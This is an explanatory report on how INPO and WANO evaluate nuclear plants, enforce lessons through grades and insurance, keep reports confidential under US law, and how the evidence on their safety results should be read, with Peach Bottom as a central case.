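The fullest outside description of an INPO evaluation comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 and 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers who joined for that one inspection and had to come from other utilities. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent in advance, two weeks on site and a week writing the report, and sometimes another week reviewing it with INPO's president.

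INPO visited each of the 66 American sites every 24 months, or about 33 a year, which meant filling roughly 660 places on teams. Since each inspector did four or five inspections a year, INPO needed about 50 permanent inspectors, a similar number of loaned staff and some 220 short-term peers each year. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors, but that also paid for training, analysis and other work.

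Evaluators read files and watch people work. They observe operators handling simulated emergencies and, where possible, starting up, shutting down or refuelling the reactor. They assess nine technical areas, including operations, maintenance and radiation protection, and also judge how well the plant learns from operating experience. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its evaluators do not write their reports as checklists.

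The teams also check whether plants have acted on specific lessons. INPO describes the process in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), a chapter about its work that appears in the American government's report under an international safety treaty. INPO now sends out lessons as INPO Event Reports, at four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in Level 1 and 2 reports, and evaluators verify on site that the plant's actions have been effective. Level 3 and 4 reports contain no recommendations, and members use them as appropriate.

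INPO seldom issues Level 1 reports. *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*, on weak performance by operating crews, was the first since 2014, according to WANO's *The value of Member Engagement in Atlanta Centre*. Members helped to write it from the beginning, whereas INPO had previously asked them to comment on a finished document. Plant managers who help to draft a recommendation are probably less likely to dismiss it later as impractical. INPO credits the report with reversing an adverse trend in operations, though it is judging its own work.

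Loaned staff do much of this work. INPO has about 375 employees, about 305 of them permanent, and loaned and liaison employees make up about a third of its technical staff. It expected utilities to provide about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. These people know how plants currently work, and they take home what they see elsewhere, as INPO's first president wanted. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, which lets it hire evaluators who know as much as the people they evaluate. The oil spill commission contrasted this with government agencies, which often cannot afford such staff.

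INPO has scaled back some of its visits since 2021. Full WANO peer reviews, with teams of 18 to 25 people, now alternate with "continuum site visits," which take place two years after each full review. A continuum visit has a core team of four, including one person from industry, and INPO adds people according to the plant's performance. INPO can therefore send fewer people to plants that perform well, but it has to know beforehand which plants those are.

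### Grades, chief executives and insurance

INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the result at a closing meeting. Evaluators often add impressions they cannot yet support with figures, so that the company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant's results.

According to the oil spill commission, INPO's president also gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room at its annual conference and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5, which would lead to a shutdown, since the late 1980s. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Those with low grades usually described what they were doing about the causes, and others might offer to lend them staff. At the larger dinner,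 INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

This meeting put pressure on the people who controlled the budget. A plant manager may know that maintenance is poor but lack the money to improve it. The chief executive could find the money, and now had to explain the plant's condition to 25 other chief executives whose businesses would suffer if it had an accident. INPO still holds the conference. The NRC's chair, David Wright, took part in a discussion there in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

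If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the member's board. INPO can also call the company's representatives before its own board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership.

Suspension would be expensive because of insurance. The owners of most American plants insure against damage to the plant, decontamination and loss of power output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company. NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with top INPO grades. It also requires policyholders to be active members of INPO or show equivalent oversight, a condition John Selby had hoped for when the utilities were planning INPO in 1979. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, no company had ever tried to meet the requirement without INPO membership, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed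 ending coverage for a company that left INPO.

In 2011, NEIL's staff could look at INPO's grades in INPO's office but did not receive copies. By 2025, members insured with NEIL had instructed INPO to make copies of its evaluation reports available to NEIL, which reviews them for anything that might affect whether it can insure a plant.

The commission called the financial incentive "tremendous" but gave no premium figures, so the value of a better grade is uncertain. The risk of losing cover altogether is probably the stronger incentive. A company can pay a somewhat higher premium for years, but few could afford to run a reactor with no insurance against damage to it.

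### Peach Bottom

The commission regarded the shutdown of Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, as the case that established INPO's authority. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant, which belonged to a group of owners. The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns against nuclear hazards, reports that INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 and called the problems "longstanding", and that a year later they concluded performance was still declining. INPO scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent the company letters detailing its concerns.

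Philadelphia Electric later said it had been working on its problems since 1984 and had seemed to be making progress in spring 1986, but admitted it had not corrected the root causes of the operators' behaviour.

The NRC had its own warnings about the plant. *Enforcement History*, an internal NRC memorandum by Gallo, listed the agency's more serious enforcement actions against the plant from April 1981 onwards. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency did not charge the company with a violation.

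On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received information that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company nuclear plant had been sleeping on duty. A week later, after confirming enough of it, the agency gave the company 36 hours to shut down the plant's one reactor still running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the information came from a tip and that night-shift operators had been doing so for at least five months. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that operators had also left the control room area unattended at times.

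The oil spill commission gave INPO more credit than these documents support. It wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown, but the NRC's notice, written soon after the order, attributes the order to information received the week before. INPO's warnings may have made NRC officials more willing to believe the tip, but 27 months of warnings alone had not led the company to correct the problem or the NRC to close the plant.

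INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. Philadelphia Electric could not restart it without the NRC's agreement. The company submitted a recovery plan, which a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticism, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and several other senior executives lost their jobs.

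The NRC also kept up pressure on the company. Its chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's executives in September 1987, and a spokesman said it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). In 1988 the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first fines against individual operators (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*). The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. The agency allowed a restart in April 1989, two years after the order, when its staff were satisfied that the company had dealt with what they called a lax "culture" (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant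 Shut for Napping*).

*Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group often critical of the industry, takes a harsher view of the managers. It describes the sleeping as a deliberate practice that they knew of and tolerated. If so, INPO could achieve little by writing to those managers, who already knew about it. INPO now also evaluates company headquarters, about every six years, and meets a utility's board when invited. A board may be able to act when managers are part of the problem.

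### WANO's peer reviews

WANO uses its peer reviews much as INPO uses its evaluations. Dixon (2016), in *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris*, wrote that members must carry out corrective actions in response to SOERs "as part of their membership", which is firmer than the expectation in WANO's general description of its reports. Review teams check each recommendation and whether the plant's actions worked, so a plant cannot satisfy them just by showing that it responded.

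WANO also helps members act on an SOER before it reviews their progress. About six months after a new SOER, WANO's Paris centre holds a workshop where someone who helped write it explains the purpose of each recommendation. Members compare their difficulties and discuss how reviewers will assess the results. Workshops have covered the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident and open phase events, in which a plant loses one of the three phases of its electricity supply. Knowing how reviewers will judge them should help staff make the right changes, but it could also tempt them to prepare for the review instead of the hazard.

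WANO's members can also ask for a support mission, in which experts visit to help with a specific problem. INPO, which runs WANO's Atlanta centre, gives priority to plants that are performing poorly. If a plant wants help with a maintenance task, the visiting team includes someone from a plant that does that task particularly well.

WANO cannot put pressure on members in some of the ways INPO can. American chief executives gave INPO its authority through its board, and INPO can require a struggling American plant to take recovery measures. Members of WANO's Atlanta centre outside the United States, which include companies in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates, follow the same policy voluntarily. Their obligation is therefore weaker than an American company's, even when INPO's own staff carry out the review.

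WANO's members also have no single regulator or insurer in common. At Peach Bottom, the NRC could keep the plant shut while INPO criticised the recovery plan. A WANO team that finds similar problems has to rely on the member's chief executive and national regulator to act. NEIL's premiums and membership condition give American companies a financial reason to listen to INPO, but nothing comparable seems to apply across WANO's membership. WANO strengthened its reviews after Fukushima, but it still depends more than INPO does on members' willingness to act.

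### How checks fail

A plant can close a recommendation on paper without reducing the danger. Its staff might respond to a warning about a stuck valve by circulating a memo and marking the item complete, without having crews practise for the event. They can also choose the wrong remedy, as the staff of Three Mile Island did with their indicator light. Evaluators can catch the first mistake by watching a crew in the simulator. They will find it harder to judge a plant's response to a recommendation about corrosion, because the results may take years to appear.

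A similar problem came to light at Davis-Besse in 2002, when staff found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In comments in the NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results*, the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to long-standing failures in the plant's corrective-action process, through which staff are supposed to record and fix known problems. The NRC's performance indicators had not picked up these failures. The group also accused plant owners of lobbying to change the indicators' thresholds to keep their results in the best band. The indicators are separate from INPO's grades, although the NRC calculates some of them from data that INPO collects. In 2003, after several such events, INPO began visiting plants to check for this kind of leak and corrosion.

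Reviewers may also be reluctant to criticise their peers, who may one day evaluate the reviewers' own plants. The industry also pays for the reviews. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether industry funding compromises its impartiality. The same question applies to evaluators paid by AI developers.

In 2011, between 80 and 90 per cent of plants had a 1 or 2, INPO's top two grades, which could mean that most plants had become very good or that evaluators had become lenient. At Peach Bottom, at least, INPO's evaluators were blunt in private more than two years before the plant was shut down. Keeping peers from inspecting their own company and mixing them with permanent staff should also help prevent leniency.

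Finally, a grade can be out of date. If visits are 24 months apart and a plant starts to decline at a random time between them, the next team will arrive 12 months later on average, and it could take almost 24. On that schedule, a bad practice that lasts five months has less than a one-in-four chance of overlapping with a two-week visit. Even if a visit did overlap with a practice such as sleeping on shift, operators would be unlikely to sleep while evaluators were in the control room.

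INPO has tried to fill these gaps since 2014 by monitoring plants between visits. Each assigned INPO employee follows about six plants and sends each plant's leaders a summary twice a quarter. INPO's senior leaders meet every quarter to discuss every plant in the Atlanta region, with a utility's chief nuclear officer observing. Depending on the results, INPO assigns each plant to one of three levels of attention, and a plant in serious decline may have to accept a recovery plan.

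Monitoring works best for problems that show up in performance data. In late 2023 and early 2024, the number of scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, rose after two record-low years. INPO traced much of the rise to equipment such as feedwater systems and main transformers, and called for repairs and for action by both suppliers and plants. Such data would probably not have shown that a crew was asleep on a quiet night shift at Peach Bottom, which the NRC learned about from a tip.

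## Keeping reports candid: secrecy, the regulator and the law

INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for more than two years that Peach Bottom was in decline, but it did not publish the warnings. Members of INPO and WANO regard this privacy as a condition of sharing information, because they tell the two bodies things they would leave out of a public report. American law mostly lets them keep such information private, though it took an eight-year dispute to settle this.

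### Why members want privacy

Much of what evaluators want to know is embarrassing but not illegal. For example, a shift supervisor may admit that a drill went badly or that a manager discourages questions. If that remark could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, the supervisor may well say less, and the company's lawyers may well want to sit in on the interview. Evaluators would also have to consider how each sentence of their report would look to outsiders.

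In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO names confidentiality as one of six characteristics that make self-regulation work. It argues that plant staff speak frankly because they trust INPO to use what they say "privately and constructively". It adds that if outsiders misused its reports, INPO would find it harder to get information from members and to tell them candidly what to improve.

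WANO's leaders gave a similar reason in the foreword to its *2014 Year-End Highlights Report*. They had just created a category of documents for open distribution, but said they would still protect members' sensitive information because of "the ongoing need for confidentiality so that member performance can be evaluated". In September 2014 WANO's governing board had also approved a policy of grading plants, and these grades would be its most sensitive judgements about members.

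INPO's members must not pass its reports to anyone outside their companies, and they should avoid bringing INPO or its documents into litigation. Someone suing a utility could use a frank evaluation to show that managers had known of a weakness. Despite INPO's rule, a judge may order a company to hand over documents that are relevant to a case. American courts have also been reluctant to recognise a privilege for a company's criticism of itself. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply such a privilege to a cruise line's routine safety reviews.

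### Who may read what

From the start, INPO meant to share lessons widely but only within the industry. In a letter to the NRC in March 1982, it promised that the lessons from SEE-IN would be "fully accessible to all utilities". INPO restricted even its general description of the programme, which members and participants could copy only for internal use.

Whether other members learn a plant's name depends on the document. Notices on NUCLEAR NOTEPAD identified the utility because readers had to know whom to call. INPO does not share the details of a plant's evaluation or training accreditation with other members, and it keeps information about individual employees private. However, when the oil spill commission studied INPO, chief executives heard every site's grade at their annual conference.

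| Document | Other members | NRC | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee Event Report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| INPO's and WANO's lessons from events | Yes | Receives INPO's final documents | Only what INPO or WANO chooses to release |
| INPO evaluation or WANO peer review of an American plant | Not the details | May read it at the plant or in Atlanta | No |
| WANO performance figures for a named American plant | Benchmarks for comparison | On request | Staff radiation doses only |

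The insurer, NEIL, gets copies of evaluation reports because it may have to pay for an accident. People who live near the plant could also lose a lot in an accident, but they have no right to see the reports.

### The agreement with the NRC

In its 1982 letter endorsing SEE-IN, the NRC urged every utility to take part, because the network could reach its full potential only if all of them reported events and acted on INPO's warnings. The NRC relied on this exchange but did not control it, so it needed some way to see what INPO was finding.

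The NRC and INPO set out the terms in the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) and reworded them slightly in 2010. A successor took effect in September 2013, according to Law Insider's copy of the agreement (2016). INPO's 2025 summary of the current terms is consistent with the main provisions of the older text. The 2007 agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever it thinks its duties require this, though it will try to tell INPO first.

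The agreement gives the NRC fairly full access to general lessons. In periodic calls, INPO tells NRC staff which events it has judged significant and which documents it is preparing. It sends the finished documents to the agency, which puts them on its internal network and keeps them from the public. INPO marks them as proprietary and supplies a sworn statement explaining why they should be withheld. The NRC shares less with INPO, because it generally cannot share information that it withholds from the public.

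When the NRC decides whether to warn the industry about an issue, it may consider INPO's work, but it may not stay silent just because INPO has dealt with the issue. This provision reduces the risk of another silence like the one after Davis-Besse.

Access to evaluations is more restricted. NRC inspectors may read a report at the plant, and NRC managers may read reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta. This helps INPO keep the reports confidential, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, covers only records the agency has obtained and controls. A report that an inspector reads at the plant and hands back probably doesn't count as an agency record. NRC staff may also watch an evaluation if the plant agrees, but regional staff would not normally do so in their own region.

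The NRC has also limited its use of INPO's findings. It will intervene to correct a problem INPO has found only if the problem is significant for safety and the agency has no other reasonable way to do its job. If an INPO evaluation leads a utility to discover a violation, the NRC applies its policy for violations that utilities find themselves, which is generally more lenient. This resembles a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against whoever made it, or to use it less, but the protection is weaker because the NRC can depart from the agreement.

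When INPO staff notice something that a plant may have to report, they tell the utility's managers, who can assess it and report it themselves. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal regulations and has not reported it, INPO is responsible for making sure that the regulator, the NRC, hears of it. INPO's confidentiality therefore mainly protects weaknesses that break no rule, such as poor leadership or slow progress on repairs. Evaluators still have to decide when a weakness has become a violation, and outsiders cannot check how they decide.

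INPO and the NRC both try to keep INPO from becoming an arm of the government. Their coordination meetings are for exchanging information, and the NRC may not use them to seek INPO's advice on policy. One reason for this rule may be a 1972 federal law that requires most outside committees advising agencies to meet in public. The NRC puts the minutes of the coordination meetings in its public files. It also agreed not to cite INPO's training documents as a way of meeting NRC requirements. Citing them could in effect turn a private and partly confidential standard into law.

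### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

Anyone could request the INPO documents that the NRC did hold. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, requested a series of INPO reports on the construction and operation of nuclear plants. These probably included the SERs and SOERs from SEE-IN. INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent, according to Cowen's case summary *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC refused the request, and the group sued.

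The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) describes the litigation in detail. The NRC relied on the fourth exemption of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information the government obtains from others. Under a test dating from 1974, an agency could withhold business information if releasing it was likely to make such information harder for the agency to get in the future or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

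The NRC had trouble meeting this test for INPO's reports, because it could compel plants to supply this kind of information and so could hardly claim that it would lose access altogether. The trial judge nevertheless ruled for the agency in 1986. A year later, a panel of the appeals court for the District of Columbia sent the case back, asking for evidence of exactly how publication would reduce the quality of the reports. INPO then joined the case, and the judge ruled for the NRC again in 1990, mainly because the reports helped the agency regulate efficiently. A second appeals panel still found that the NRC and INPO had not met the test.

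Two of that panel's three judges suggested that the full court reconsider the test. In August 1992 the full court kept the test for information that companies must give the government, but voted seven to four to adopt a new rule for information they give voluntarily. An agency may withhold such information if the company does not normally make that kind of material public. INPO did not normally release its reports, so the NRC could keep them secret.

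The majority reasoned that the interests of both the government and the company depend on whether the company must supply the information. If it must, the government can always demand the information, so its main concern is whether the information is reliable. The law then protects the company against commercial injury. If the company volunteers the information, it can stop, so the government's concern is whether it will keep getting any. In that case the law protects the company's privacy, whatever the company's reasons for wanting privacy.

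Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, dissented and would have kept the old test. One objection to the new rule was that an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing to treat it as voluntarily submitted, even though the agency could demand it. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 March 1993, the U.S. Department of Justice reported.

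### Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court replaced the 1974 test for compulsory information as well. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The trial judge ordered the figures released because she did not expect publication to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the wording of the Act does not require such harm. It held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

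The distinction between voluntary and compulsory information, which INPO's victory had depended on, lost most of its importance. INPO's reports would probably still qualify as confidential, because INPO keeps them private and its agreement with the NRC provides an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

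Harm may still matter because Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 2016. An agency can now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The amendment did not apply to the newspaper's request, which was older, and judges have disagreed about what it requires for business information. If someone requested INPO's reports today, the NRC might have to explain what harm releasing them would do.

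### Competition law

American competition law gives no general immunity to a safety body formed by an industry. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or divide up customers whatever the justification, and they judge most other agreements by their effects on competition. An exchange of safety reports would normally be judged by its effects. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

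An exchange can break the law if members use it to coordinate prices or output. Nuclear operators have to be careful because the date a reactor will shut down for repairs is both safety information and market information. A long shutdown can raise electricity prices by removing a large supply.

A safety body can also harm a competitor of its members by excluding it or condemning its product. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for the conduct of officials on one of its boiler safety committees. One official worked for the leading maker of a safety device, and the company used the committee's interpretation of the society's code to persuade customers that a rival's device was unsafe. INPO's power to suspend a member creates a similar risk, since a suspended utility could lose its insurance and claim that its competitors had shut it out.

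The antitrust risk was smaller in 1979, when utilities mostly served separate territories at prices set by state regulators, though the Atomic Energy Act expressly left the antitrust laws in force. Some of INPO's members now compete. INPO treats power market data as unsuitable for sharing and expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously, so INPO has not kept rivals out of the business. INPO does not describe these practices as antitrust measures, but they remove much of what would worry a competition authority.

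INPO aims to give WANO all its event reports and guidelines, but says that increasingly complex American export controls have recently reduced this sharing.

### Whether the public should see more

People outside the industry can read Licensee Event Reports and the NRC's assessment of each plant, which it posts online, but not INPO's grades or the reasons for them. They therefore cannot tell whether INPO is strict or whether a plant's owner is ignoring it.

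The NRC sees the reports on the public's behalf, but this justifies the secrecy only if the agency acts on what it sees. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the NRC had let reactors run for years with known safety flaws, and that its relations with the industry had led many observers to consider it captured. The complaint is thirty years old and was about the NRC's delays, but it weakens the idea that a regulator's private access can replace public access.

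Peach Bottom is the critics' best evidence. INPO's private warnings did not make the company correct its problems, and residents could not press the company or the NRC about warnings they had never seen. Publishing the warnings might have got the problems fixed sooner, but it might also have led the company to dispute the findings in public and cooperate less with the next INPO team.

The evidence that publication would end candour is weaker than the industry's confidence suggests. INPO and WANO base this claim on experience, but they also benefit from secrecy. In the Critical Mass case, two appeals panels asked for proof that publication would damage the reports, and neither was satisfied. The full court then changed the rule, so INPO never had to supply the proof. INPO complained in 1982 that the public Licensee Event Reports often contained too little detail, which suggests that companies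 write less when anyone can read the result. But plant staff might also write thin reports because the form asks for little or because they are busy.

Counts of confidential reports are also inconclusive. WANO's members submitted 2,352 event reports in 2014, about five for each of the world's reactors and 39 per cent more than in 2013. Plants may have become more willing to report, or they may have had more events. WANO's staff can read the reports to find out which, but the public can see only the total.

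The IAEA is a partial comparison. It sends teams of international experts to review plants when governments request it, and it publishes many of their reports. The reviews have evidently continued despite publication, but they may be less blunt than INPO's, and a government that expects a bad result need not invite a team. A better test would compare what staff told the same evaluators before and after the publication rules changed.

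The case for secrecy is stronger for evaluations than for general lessons. An evaluation depends on what staff say in interviews, and it criticises a named company. A lesson from an event at an American plant often starts from a Licensee Event Report, which has already made the plant's name and the basic facts public. INPO could probably publish more of its lessons without losing much candour, especially if it left out interview comments. Its members might still object because their dues provide most of its annual budget of about $110 million, and other companies could read the lessons for free.

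## What the evidence says about results

INPO keeps its grades and reports private, so outsiders have to judge the sharing of operating experience by what happens at the plants. American reactors have run far more smoothly since 1980, but the NRC, the utilities and INPO all changed their practices at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Operators failed to prevent damage at Davis-Besse in 2002 and at Fukushima in 2011, although both hazards were already known in the industry.

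### The American record

The longest data series is for scrams, which are sudden reactor shutdowns. A scram usually begins with an equipment fault or an operator's mistake and strains the rest of the plant, so each one slightly raises the chance of something worse.

| Period | What the figure counts | Scrams per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | Unplanned scrams at 47 older plants | About 5.4 |
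| 1980–85 | Unplanned scrams at the same plants | About 3.7 |
| 1986–91 | Unplanned scrams at the same plants | About 1.8 |
| Fiscal year 1999 | Automatic scrams, all American reactors | 0.64 |
| Fiscal year 2008 | Automatic scrams, all American reactors | 0.29 |
| 2011–2026 | Automatic scrams, unofficial tally | About 0.3 |

The first three rows are calculated from totals in *Learning by Accident*, by the economists David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996). The next two come from the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*. The last is an estimate from *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally of 779 scrams since 2011 on NukeWorker, a website for people in the trade. Operators started 315 of those by hand, and the later rows exclude manual scrams. Adding them at the same ratio would raise the 2008 figure to about 0.5, still roughly a tenth of the rate before Three Mile Island.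 In the mid-1990s, *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks*, by the trade journalists Schuler and Burkhart, reported a similar fall of almost 90 per cent since 1980. Most of the improvement therefore came in the first fifteen years, and the rate seems to have changed little since 2008.

The rate for a single year can be misleading. It rose from 0.44 in fiscal 2002 to 0.75 in fiscal 2003, partly because the August 2003 blackout shut down nine American reactors at once.

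The NRC also counts significant events, the ones its staff consider most serious. The rate fell from nearly one per reactor a year at the end of the 1980s to less than one a year for every ten reactors by about 2000. The agency watches such measures for signs of worsening safety, and its *Industry Trends* reported no statistically significant adverse trend through fiscal 2011.

Plants also produce more electricity. The capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant generates, averaged less than 60 per cent in 1980. It averaged 88 per cent from 1996 to 2009 in the data used in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), and has since been above 90 per cent in most years. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a report by the industry's lobbying organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, brings together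 the public indicators and calls the picture they provide "unequivocal". The figures support its claim that plants run better, but severe accidents are so rare that it is harder to establish whether plants that run better are also less likely to have one.

### What a low scram rate leaves out

Before the accident at Three Mile Island 2, the neighbouring reactor, Three Mile Island 1, had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage of any plant in the economists' sample, at a quarter of the average. Both reactors belonged to the same company, and David and colleagues note that both had the valve flaw that contributed to the accident.

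Close attention to shutdown counts can also change how operators behave. In September 1989 INPO's president wrote to the NRC that emphasis by the agency, state regulators and the public on counts of scrams and forced outages could cause operators to develop unsafe practices. An operator may hesitate to order a shutdown that will spoil the plant's record. David and colleagues thought operators had little room to delay, since safety systems trip the reactor automatically at fixed limits and the NRC had tightened reporting in 1984. Their argument holds for automatic scrams, but it does not cover slow deterioration that never reaches a limit, such as a leak.

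In the same year, the NRC found that the general improvement might be levelling off. Six of its seven indicators had flattened or risen slightly, while automatic scrams kept falling. Plants may have found scrams easier to reduce than other problems, and they may have worked hardest on scrams because everyone was watching that number.

Counts of reported events have a different weakness. They depend on how willing people are to report. In slides from June 2017, the economist Romain Bizet studied significant safety events at French nuclear stations and concluded that local monitoring made plant managers comply better with the reporting rules but did not affect the care they took over safety.

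### Separating the causes

INPO was only one of many changes after 1979. The NRC told plants to redesign their control rooms and train operators better, inspected them more often, and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry increased its training staff eightfold. It had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by 66 per cent in the decade after the accident. INPO contributed to the improvement in training by accrediting programmes, but simulators help crews whether or not plants share their event reports.

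David and colleagues tried to measure the improvement more carefully than a simple count allows. A plant that stands idle cannot have an unplanned outage, and one that has just restarted after long repairs is more likely to have one. They therefore estimated the risk that a running reactor would shut down unexpectedly after *t* days of operation:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*a* + *b* · *x*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the pattern of risk that all plants share, *a* sets the level of risk for each plant in each period, and *x* describes the circumstances of that run, such as the time since the last refuelling. From the values of *a*, they found that the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any.

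The economists gave two reasons to think that the reforms had caused much of the improvement. First, plants usually improve fastest when they are new, but these improved fastest in the late 1980s, when most were well into their second decade and the slower reforms had taken hold. Second, the worst plants improved most: 12 of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest. Some of that could be chance, because a plant that had an unlucky run in the late 1970s would tend to look better later anyway. The economists rejected this explanation because the best plants had not got worse. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a general improvement could have hidden a drift back towards the average among the best plants.

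Reactors that shared a site and an operator had similar records in 10 of the 11 cases the study could compare, but similar reactors run by different companies could have very different ones. In 1986–91, the risk at both Peach Bottom reactors was still about 95 per cent of the industry's average before Three Mile Island, while the average plant had nearly halved its risk. These results support INPO's attention to managers but provide less evidence about the value of circulating event reports.

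This study followed the same plants throughout, so the retirement of old designs explains little of the fall. Small, old reactors were overrepresented among those with the lowest risk. Regulation before a plant opened may also have mattered. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American licensing, found that reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had lower rates of reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences. Longer reviews may have led to better plants, or cautious owners may have been more willing to accept long reviews.

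By the end of 1980, every American utility that was operating or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO, so comparing members with non-members cannot isolate its effect. INPO itself could run a better test, because it knows when it issued each SOER and its evaluators have recorded which plants carried out the recommendations properly. If sharing works, the kind of event each SOER covers should have become rarer at those plants than at the ones that were slow to act. INPO has not published such a comparison.

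### What reactor sales reveal about safety

The best-known statistical study of safety at American plants is about ownership. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Others expected them to manage the plants better, since they would bear the cost of an outage, while a regulated utility could often pass it on to customers.

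Hausman compared reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after each sale. She used NRC data on 103 reactors for five measures that owners would find hard to hide: unplanned shutdowns and power changes (which the NRC calls initiating events), fires, serious enforcement actions, and two measures of workers' radiation doses. For the three kinds of event that can be counted, she estimated an equation of this form:

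log(expected events) = reactor effect + year effect + β × (1 if sold, 0 if not)

The reactor effect accounts for lasting differences between plants, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed at all plants in the same year. With both included, the sale changes the expected number of events by a proportion of e^β − 1. For unplanned shutdowns and power changes, β was −0.192, which is a fall of 17 per cent.

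| Measure | Change after sale | Change after sale at a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' total radiation dose | −25% | −93% (very imprecise) |

None of the results in the middle column was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the estimates for shutdowns and enforcement actions in the right-hand column were. Hausman treated output separately because the sold reactors ran for more of the year, which gave more time for something to go wrong. The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), concludes that safety improved after the sales. A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), weakens that conclusion. It corrected what it called problems of method and data in this line of research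 and found much smaller effects on unplanned shutdowns. When it left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant.

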